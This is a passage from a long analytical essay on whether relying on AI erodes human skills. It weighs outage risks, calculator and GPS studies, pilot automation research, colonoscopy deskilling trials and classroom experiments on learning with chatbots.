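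This makes Cordasco's burden of proof hard to accept as a general rule. He is right that nobody can keep every skill just in case. But a firm that keeps a skill it doesn't need wastes some money and can stop next year, while a firm that drops one it does need may find that nobody is left to teach it. His rule is reasonable for skills that are quick to relearn. If relearning takes years, whoever wants to drop the skill should have to show the error records first, especially since the employer or the AI company is more likely to have them than the worker is.

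### When the tool goes away

All these calculations depend on the tool being available. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article about the government's de facto licensing of AI. People who relied on those models for their work had to manage without them for 19 days.

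In the worked example, a worker would do about 52 tasks in 19 days. Assume the skilled worker can do all of these by hand and the unskilled worker can do none. In a year with one 19-day outage, the skill then earns back its $10,000 if each missed task costs more than about $190. But an outage of one company's models matters to the dependence argument only if users have no other adequate tool. Most users could have switched to an older model or a competitor's, and for many tasks this would have been good enough.

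Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was something like an experiment on this. The country's data protection authority announced the ban on Friday, March 31, saying there was no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

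Later studies suggest the effect was smaller or more mixed. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate fall in productivity of 8.7 percent. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. These results vary too much for the figure of one half to be reliable. Still, all the studies indicate that some programmers were relying on ChatGPT when it was only a few months old.

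The ban didn't really force programmers to fall back on their own skill, so the quick recovery doesn't necessarily show that they did. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Italians also took up virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and *Beyond Code* notes that the ban's effect would look weaker than it was if people used them to get round it. The data on these networks cover all Italian internet users, so they don't show how many programmers did so.

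The programmers of 2023 had also learned their trade without ChatGPT, so they still had their skill when they lost the convenience of using it. We therefore can't infer from the ban what would happen to people who have spent years instructing agents, or who never learned to write code. They might have to stop work during an outage. That may be tolerable if it lasts a weekend and other tools are still running, but much less so if one cause, such as a new law or a failed network connection, takes away all the tools at once.

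### Where the argument succeeds

The dependence argument does work for some tasks, and four conditions pick them out.

How reliable the tool has to be depends on the stakes. In the worked example, the threshold moved by a factor of a hundred when the loss per error went from $500 to $50,000. An AI that writes captions for holiday photos can be wrong quite often and still be reliable enough, while one that works out drug doses may be too unreliable even if it does far better on every benchmark.

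A reliable tool makes the skill unnecessary only if the tool, or an adequate substitute, is available whenever the task comes up. An outage matters if it lasts longer than the task can wait. A programmer whose agent goes down on Friday can usually finish on Monday, but a doctor halfway through an examination can't wait that long.

People also have to notice failures in time to act on them, without the skill they have given up. Anyone who tries to hang a door will notice a hinge that doesn't fit. Some AI failures are just as easy to notice, such as a program that doesn't sort a list correctly. But a reader without legal training could rely for months on a legal memo that cites a real case for something the judge never said.

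Finally, the skill must have no other use that the person would miss, because the tool replaces only the skill's product. If writing essays trains thinking, as Chiang's weight room comparison assumes, students who never wrote their own would be worse off even with an AI that was always available and wrote perfect essays.

Building a tree in Java, the task that the engineer in The New Atlantis failed at, comes close to meeting the first three conditions. It is a textbook exercise that AI agents do well, several companies sell agents that can do it, and a few tests will usually reveal a broken tree. It is doubtful that the task meets the fourth condition. If being able to build a tree also helps an engineer see that a large program is badly designed, then the engineer has lost some of that judgment along with the ability to pass a coding test.

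## What calculators and satellite navigation did to the skills they replaced

In the deskilling debate, people who favour delegation point out that calculators didn't ruin mathematics, and people who worry about it reply that hardly anyone can find their way without a phone any more. Researchers have tested both claims, but the evidence on calculators is much better than the evidence on phones.

### Calculators in the classroom

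When calculators reached schools, some teachers feared that children would be unable to "count if their calculator batteries ever go dead", according to press reports quoted in *The calculator analogy*. Researchers tested this fear by teaching one group of pupils with calculators and another the same material without them. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education, with a demonstration in mathematics*, combined the results of 79 reports of such experiments, covering pupils from kindergarten to the end of high school. He republished the findings in 1986 with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, and people usually cite that version.

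Hembree separated the tests that allowed calculators from the tests that didn't. Only the tests without calculators measure unaided performance. On those, average pupils who had used calculators in class did better than those who hadn't, both at plain exercises and at solving problems. Pupils of high and low ability did about as well whether or not they had used calculators in class. But in fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten, sustained calculator use appeared to damage average pupils' basic skills.

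Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies was less favourable to calculators. Students got better at both calculation and problem solving when they could use calculators in the test as well as in class. When they couldn't use them in the test, the results were mixed, though using calculators in class didn't hold them back. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites both meta-analyses as evidence that calculators improved students' skills, which overstates what Ellington found for students working unaided.

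Neither meta-analysis is really about handing arithmetic over to a calculator. Hembree's favourable result is for calculators used alongside traditional teaching, so these pupils went on learning to do sums by hand. They mostly kept their arithmetic skills, so the studies can't show that losing them is harmless.

School studies also leave out adults who learned arithmetic and then stopped using it. Levy may well be right that their mental arithmetic has suffered. Morphenius, in *Tools that Enrich Us*, points out that the skill has uses beyond getting sums right. For example, a voter with no feel for numbers can't easily tell whether $300 million is a lot for a government to spend.

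The research on calculators is old, and many of the early studies were small and short. According to *When calculators lie*, more recent findings link calculator use to weaker mathematical skill, both at school and among habitual users. Calculator use could be the cause of weaker skill or a result of it, since a pupil who finds sums hard has more reason to use a calculator.

### Learning the skill before using the tool

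The fourth-grade result may be due to chance, since it is the only bad result among so many grades. But it could also mean that calculators do harm when children start using them while still learning the methods that calculators replace.

Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes an experiment by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz that supports the second explanation. For one class period, some third graders worked out multiplication problems themselves, while others read the answers off a calculator. Then they all took a test. Among children who had known few multiplication facts beforehand, the calculator group did worse, but the method made no difference for children who already knew some. During practice, the calculator group had completed more problems with fewer errors, so a teacher who judged by the worksheets would have chosen the wrong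 method for the weaker children.

That was a single lesson, and a British project complicates the rule that the skill must come first. It let primary pupils explore numbers freely with a calculator. *The calculator in maths curriculum*, from the Chartered College of Teaching, recounts that the project's organisers reported "a great flowering of mental calculation" in 1991. They also reported that pupils had decided for themselves not to depend on calculators. The organisers were judging their own project, but their account is believable because the children used the calculator to investigate numbers, not just to get answers. Learning the skill first probably matters less when the child is still doing the thinking.

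Examiners worry much less about arithmetic by the end of school. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, had a maths section that banned calculators until the exam went digital in the United States in 2024. Students may now use an approved calculator on every maths question. The scores therefore measure how well students do maths with a calculator, and might hardly change if their unaided arithmetic declined. Inframethodology's *Calculators, Screwdrivers, and Other Tools*, a blog post about teaching writing, recommends examining students both with and without their tools. It gives the example of a carpenter's apprentice, who can show some skill without tools by picking the right boards for a piece of furniture.

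### Drivers who follow directions

A driver who follows spoken directions comes closer to full delegation than a pupil with a calculator, because nobody makes drivers practise finding their own way. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested how well the drivers navigated virtual mazes without it.

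One maze had 12 paths leading out from a centre, in a landscape with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. The drivers saw the paths two at a time and learned which of each pair led to an object. They could memorise a response, such as turning left on seeing the pyramids, or remember where the correct path lay among the landmarks. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that a memorised left turn could lead the wrong way but a driver who had learned the layout would still choose correctly.

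Drivers who had used GPS more did somewhat worse on their first try with the new pairs and drew poorer maps of another maze. Both correlations were −0.22, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation. Statistically, GPS use accounted for about 5 percent of the differences between drivers.

Those figures compare different people at one moment, so they can't show that anybody's ability fell. Dahmani and Bohbot invited all the drivers back about three years later, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more steeply in map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and on their second try with the new pairs (−0.68). With 13 people, these correlations are very imprecise, and plausible values for the larger one run from −0.91 to −0.10. GPS use was also unrelated to change on the first try, which had shown the effect in the full group.

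The researchers argue that GPS caused the decline, because the heavier users hadn't rated their own sense of direction any lower. They reason that people using GPS to compensate for poor navigation would have said they were poor navigators. But in the same study, people's ratings of their sense of direction were a poor guide to their performance. The ratings had no relation to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then did worse on the new pairs. Some drivers may rely on GPS because they navigate badly, without realizing that they do.

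In a later meta-analysis, *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), Miola, Muffato and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found that people who used GPS more tended to know less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their sense of direction lower (−0.25). They found no significant relation between GPS use and wayfinding, or how well people reach a destination. But in most of the wayfinding experiments the GPS stayed on during the test, so the results reflect how well the person and the GPS did together. The researchers judged that about 69 percent of the 23 studies in their wider review had a moderate or high risk of bias. The correlations don't establish the direction of cause, and the researchers think the influence probably runs both ways, with weak navigators using GPS more and getting weaker as a result.

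Only two of the 23 studies followed people over time. One was Dahmani and Bohbot's. In the other, participants used GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week, and after three months their wayfinding hadn't changed significantly.

Other studies found no link between GPS use and navigation skill. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 822 Americans with a mobile game that predicts real-world wayfinding, and people who relied on GPS did no worse. *Spatial Cognition in the Field* (Stieger, Volsa and colleagues, 2026) followed 217 people in Canada and Australia for two weeks. Neither phone records of how long they used Google Maps nor their own estimates were significantly related to their spatial orientation.

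Age may explain some of the disagreement. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but navigated no worse in tests. It suggests that they may have learned to navigate before GPS was common. If so, GPS may do more to keep young drivers from learning the skill than to weaken it in older ones, but nobody has yet followed enough young drivers for long enough to know.

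### How AI differs from these tools

Even if calculators had done no harm to people's skills, that would be evidence about AI only if the two are alike in relevant ways. The most obvious difference is how often they are wrong. A calculator gets practically every sum right, so a wrong answer nearly always means someone pressed the wrong key or chose the wrong sum. Satellite navigation sometimes directs people down a closed road, but most drivers can follow it without much thought. AI's error rate depends on the task, and the best models that Kelly and colleagues tested still got a few percent of easy questions wrong. A person who finds a calculator reliable for one sum can trust it for the next, but an AI that writes good summaries may be bad at reading charts.

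Calculation errors are harder to notice than navigation errors, which a driver usually discovers on reaching the wrong place, and people were never very good at catching them. *When calculators lie* found that college students uncritically used a calculator that researchers had rigged to produce wrong answers. Inframethodology relays accounts from teachers of quantitative methods whose students don't notice that a spreadsheet result is off by a factor of a thousand, or negative when it should be positive. People were protected mainly by the calculators' accuracy, and someone who checks an AI equally carelessly doesn't have that protection. They also can't rely on the AI to sound unsure when it is wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly rated their confidence between 80 and 100 percent, whether they were right or wrong. Those models are old now, but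 the newer ones that Artificial Analysis tested also answered many questions that they should have declined.

Calculators are also much narrower than AI. A maths teacher can ban them for a term and know which skill the ban protects. Inframethodology observes that AI "generalizes" the problem, so teachers of every subject now have to decide what students should be able to do on their own. AI's breadth also affects whether people can catch errors. A manager who can't do the arithmetic in a report may still notice that its conclusion makes no sense, unless they have handed that judgment to AI too.

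The last difference is probably the most important for Cordasco, who expects people to put the effort they save into newer and more useful skills. Supporters of classroom calculators expected the same thing, and pupils who escaped tedious sums could spend more time on problem solving, but AI solves the problems as well. Margondai and colleagues suggest more generally that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, while generative AI does the composing too. They call this a hypothesis with limited early support.

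The essayist Morphenius describes wanting to understand why exponential growth and rotation in a circle use the same mathematical tool, a question that would normally have taken days or weeks of pondering. Claude supplied the key insight immediately. Morphenius was pleased but felt uneasy about skipping the pondering, which had been the higher-level work. Drivers who stop planning routes still decide where to go, and people can likewise decide what to ask an AI. Choosing questions may turn out to be the skill that matters, but it isn't obvious how anyone gets good at it without having struggled to answer some.

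### Every tool looked exceptional at first

A defender of delegation can accept all these differences and reply that each earlier tool looked exceptional too. The abacus, logarithm tables and the slide rule all raised fears of dependence, according to *The calculator analogy*, and Plato's Thamus expected writing to leave people with only the appearance of wisdom. Margondai and colleagues add a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. (People whose minds are failing may also give up their devices, so the technology needn't have protected anyone.)

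This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that AI must be different. It is a weaker reason for letting skills go, because people took the earlier fears seriously. With calculators, teachers kept teaching arithmetic by hand, and researchers spent decades studying when calculators helped and when they did harm. This caution probably contributed to the good results.

The best historical support for the dependence argument comes from ordinary drivers, who may have lost a little of their ability to navigate but still get where they are going. The US Navy, which can't assume that satellite signals will survive a war, went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars. The argument should also hold for AI on narrow tasks where it is about as dependable as a satnav and its mistakes are as obvious. The calculator studies are much weaker support for handing over a whole skill. A university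 that cites them to justify letting first-year students give all their essays to AI has misread them, because the pupils in those studies were still learning to do the sums themselves.

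## Whether experts lose skills they hand to AI

The calculator studies don't show what happens to adults who master a skill and then stop using it. Researchers have studied this question in airline pilots for decades, but only recently in people who work with AI. The most quoted result about AI comes from 19 doctors in Poland.

### How skills fade

Skills fade without practice, but some fade much faster than others. Research in the 1970s found that pilots who took a break from flying mostly kept the hand-eye skills of instrument flying, provided they had learned them well. But within a few months they got much worse at carrying out procedures from memory, doing calculations and keeping track of where they were. A later NASA presentation likewise states that hand-eye skills last without regular practice, while the ability to recall procedures and reason through steps does not.

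If the rule holds outside the cockpit, it is bad news for office workers, since drafting a contract or tracing a bug is nearly all recall and reasoning. The rule is harder to apply to a doctor who looks for growths on a screen, because that task is mainly perception. Cash and colleagues leave open whether perceptual, motor and cognitive skills decay differently when people hand them to AI, and whether people who started out more skilled lose less.

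Cash and colleagues think basic mental abilities are harder to change, based on research into cognitive training. People who practise mental tasks to become sharper overall get better at those tasks but hardly improve at anything else. If deliberate training barely raises people's basic abilities, giving up one task probably doesn't lower them much either. A doctor who gets worse at finding growths should still remember what a patient said as well as before.

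### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws on records from four Polish centres that installed an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the system switched on or off according to the date, so doctors who had got used to it still worked without it on some days. The researchers compared those unaided examinations with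 examinations from the three months before the installation. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it, to give the doctors time to learn the system.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. Only four of the doctors improved, and the true overall fall could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

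On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 percent. The doctors did somewhat better with the AI than without it, but no better than before they ever had it. This is a problem for the dependence argument. The earlier calculation from Appiah's figures, in which a six-point loss on days without AI seemed acceptable, relied on the assumption that doctors who had lost some skill would still get the AI's full benefit. Compared with where they started, the Polish doctors don't seem to have benefited at all.

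### What else could explain the fall

The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed appointments to see more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall in the rate. They couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was missing from the records of more than a third of patients.

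The doctors were also much busier. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and a busy doctor may look less carefully. The researchers couldn't check this against withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, because they didn't have that data. If rushed doctors or healthier patients were the cause, detection should have dropped on the AI days too. It was lower on those days, at 25.3 percent compared with 28.4 percent in the first period, although that difference could be chance.

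Margondai and colleagues relay another objection, that the study's secondary measures are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the average for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. The doctors found cancer in six patients before the AI arrived and in eight afterwards. These results are only partly reassuring, because the doctors found so few advanced adenomas, about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, that a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

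The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly be regression to the mean, in which a group that happens to do unusually well in one period tends to do less well in the next, with or without AI.

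Even if the fall was real and the AI caused it, it would be odd to call it skill decay, because the doctors had kept practising without AI. They did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, about four fifths as many as in the first. It would be surprising if such a small drop in practice undid 28 years of experience in three months.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to an AI's help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues offer a kinder interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may put their attention into exposing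 the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors did this. Replying to the letters, the Polish team described its study as "hypothesis-generating".

A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor's attention lapsed or their skill declined, but the two problems need different remedies. A doctor who has stopped looking hard might start again as soon as they know the AI is gone for good, whereas one who has lost the skill would need practice.

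### Attempts to find the effect again

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors lose access to the AI permanently. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

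The six experienced doctors scored 28.3 percent before they had the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the period before the AI and the period after it.

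Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may be temporary. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But this is a guess, and the Norwegian trial has other possible explanations. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. It also had no group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement over the months could have hidden a decline. And the AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, some of whom found its sound signal particularly annoying, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

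Earlier, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues put AI in half of a Japanese hospital's examination rooms and tracked detection for three years, as reported in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors, but notes that it comes from one hospital and that the team included people who had developed the AI. Doctors could also have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. (The editorial wrongly says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors. All of the Polish doctors were highly experienced.)

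Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancers more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too big for a doctor to overlook because the AI had drawn a box around something else. It seems more likely that the patients in the two sets of rooms differed in some way that the matching missed, but that would also weaken the finding that nobody lost skill, which comes from the same comparison.

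So nobody has replicated the six-point fall, and the studies that failed to find one weren't close copies of the original.

### How much the AI helps while it is on

Appiah's case for accepting the loss depends on how much the AI helps, and trials disagree about that.

In the randomised trials, detection rates were higher on average with AI. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 of these trials, with 38,986 patients. The system that the Polish centres used raised the detection rate by about 26 percent, which would increase a doctor's rate from 28 percent to 35 percent. The system used in the Norwegian trial raised it by about 15 percent.

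Experienced doctors in ordinary practice may gain much less. In a trial at five German practices, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, the detection rate was 34.5 percent with AI and 32.9 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The ten doctors had each done over 10,000 colonoscopies, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. The researchers estimated that confirming such a small gain would have required more than 6,000 patients per group.

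Budzyń and colleagues argue that many trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. In a typical trial the same doctors work both with and without AI, so if using it makes them worse at working without it, the AI looks better by comparison. In Poland, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it, which looks like a success to anyone who doesn't know that the rate was 28.4 percent before they started using AI.

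A large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), avoids this problem. The Veterans Health Administration gave AI to randomly chosen facilities first, so doctors at the facilities still waiting had no AI to get used to. Detection rates rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with AI and slipped from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at those without it, a gain of nearly five percentage points relative to the facilities still waiting. The gain didn't depend on how good the doctors were at the start. At least some of the AI's benefit is therefore real, but the study doesn't show how the doctors with AI would have done without it, and it concludes that deskilling "remains undetermined".

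With a gain of five points when the AI is on and a loss of six when it is off, the break-even point from Appiah's figures rises only from half of examinations to about 55 percent. With the German gain of 1.6 points, it rises to about 79 percent. A hospital with AI in every room would exceed either break-even point, but the detection rate may overstate the AI's benefit because tiny adenomas count the same as large ones. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a trial at centres that already had high detection rates, found that most of the extra adenomas were tiny and that doctors found about as many advanced ones with the AI as without. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

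### What pilots keep and what they lose

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have, and researchers can test them in a simulator, where every pilot faces the same flight. This avoids the biggest problem with the Polish study, which is that no two patients are alike.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*), diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next (Margondai and colleagues). Without a map, a pilot has to build and keep updating a mental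 picture of where the aircraft is, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep these cognitive skills better if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies. This suggests that following an AI's work closely gives its users some practice. But staying engaged is hard. Casner says that pilots start thinking about other things when everything goes to plan.

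Hand-flying skills are more vulnerable than the study of 16 pilots suggests. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a runway approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. Recent practice was a much better predictor of their precision than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots are the ones at risk, because they make only a few flights a month and automation does most of the flying. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A pilot whose skills are "reasonably well retained" may still drift measurably further from the ideal path than a better-practised colleague, and land perfectly well.

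An older study, described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, had a worse result. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the level required for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five. They had presumably met that standard once, so their skills seem to have declined, though they believed they were still highly skilled.

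None of these studies tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, which would be the best evidence. Still, the research on pilots gives more reason than the research on doctors to think that disuse matters. Haslbeck and Hörmann found the pattern that skill decay should produce, in which performance depends on how recently someone has practised and long experience doesn't make up for a gap.

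### Recruiters, accountants and worried clinicians

For most other professions, the evidence is self-reported. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI in hiring. The recruiters believed that they made the final decisions, but AI often wrote the job requirements, drew up the criteria for judging interviews and summarised what candidates had said. By the time recruiters chose between two people, AI had determined much of the information they saw. Many hadn't freely chosen to work this way, since their managers expected them to use AI and applicants were using it too. The recruiters reported only small gains in efficiency.

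Surati and colleagues conclude that the recruiters were losing expertise, both in hiring and in deciding when to use AI at all, and that the problem was worst among juniors. But two of the recruiters had been in the job for only a year or two, so they may never have developed that expertise (never-skilling). The researchers worried that recruiters would be embarrassed to admit to deskilling, so they worded the question to make it seem normal. That may have drawn out honest answers, or it may have encouraged people to report a loss they hadn't noticed before. The researchers approached 560 people on LinkedIn, and the 19 who took part may well have had more to say about AI than the rest.

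In a 2026 survey of American health workers, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). These figures measure how common the concern is and don't show whether clinicians' skills have declined.

People are poor judges of their own decline and can overestimate or underestimate it. The 30 pilots thought their skills were fine when they weren't. A recruiter who feels rusty may have lost only confidence, or may be comparing the dull work of checking summaries with a flattering memory of the old job. Interviews can still tell researchers things that a test can't, such as which tasks people have stopped doing and whether anyone asked them first. Those tasks are where skills are most likely to have been lost, but confirming a loss requires testing people without the tool.

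One group of accountants lost skills after using an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher, found that when they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. Lenharo points out that the software wasn't AI, but this is a much clearer case of deskilling than the Polish one because the accountants had actually gone years without doing the work.

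### What would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor spends one period with AI and another without it, in random order. That would be a big improvement, but a crossover trial works best when the first period doesn't affect the second, and the worry about deskilling is that using AI affects how doctors later perform without it. A good test would therefore also need a control group of doctors who never get the AI, to show how much detection changes for other reasons, such as the closure of a screening programme.

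The researchers would have to measure unaided performance before the AI arrives and then perhaps every three months for a few years. With only one later measurement, they couldn't tell a slow decline from a sudden drop that levels off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and record results with and without it separately. They mean this as a safeguard, but if hospitals chose the days without AI at random, the records would also supply much of the data the researchers need.

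To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a study needs about 820 examinations in each group, slightly more than the Polish study had. To detect a fall half that size, it needs about 3,400, and still more because examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. The American veterans' study was big enough, with more than 35,000 examinations at the facilities that had AI. If those facilities had switched the AI off on random days, the study might have shown whether doctors lose skill when they use it.

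Finally, the researchers should take the AI away and measure whether and how fast the skill returns. A recovery within days would mean that the doctors had only stopped looking hard. If they needed weeks of practice, they had lost some skill but could regain it, and a hospital could work out what the retraining would cost. Cash and colleagues list refresher training, and how often people would need it, among the open questions. The Norwegian trial came closest to this test, but it combined all the results after the AI's removal into one figure, so a two-week dip would barely show. Its records include the timing of the examinations, so the researchers could still check for such a dip.

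## Whether beginners learn a skill while AI does the task

Unlike the Polish doctors, who had decades of skill to lose, beginners don't yet have a skill that could decline. To find out whether AI stops them learning, researchers therefore have to let some beginners practise with AI and others without it, then give everyone the same test with no AI.

The marks people get while practising with AI measure the person and the AI together, so they are a poor guide to what the person has learned. A student who copies a good chatbot's answers gets good marks but skips working the answers out, which is how much of the learning happens. Something similar happens at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of taxi drivers in which AI route suggestions made the less skilled drivers more productive but no more skilled.

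### Maths practice with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PNAS published the study in 2025. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 percent of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

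The researchers varied only how the classes practiced. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others also had an open chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guided tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had also given the tutor the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

These are the average scores out of 100, allowing for students' earlier grades:

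| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and made almost no difference to exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the textbook group last, although it did at least as well on the exam as either of the other groups. The true fall in exam scores caused by the open chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten points.

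Bastani and colleagues think the students were copying the chatbot's answers. They asked the open chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51 percent of the time. Students did worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong. If the students had been studying the chatbot's reasoning, its reasoning errors should also have misled them on the matching exam questions, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high school students should find arithmetic errors much easier to catch.

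The result probably still applies to current models, although they make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4. If the chatbot's errors didn't cause the poor exam scores, a more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores further without improving exam scores, and students would have even less reason to try the problems themselves.

Students with the open chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

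Students with the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as students with a textbook, but learned no more. The experiment can't show which feature prevented the harm, because the tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions to work from. The exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the differences would have lasted until the end of term.

### Programmers learning a new library

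Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers on Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio is a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there.

The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. They could all search the web, but a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution to both tasks. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. They had to explain the library's concepts, read code and find errors, which are skills people need to check an AI's code. They didn't have to write code in the quiz.

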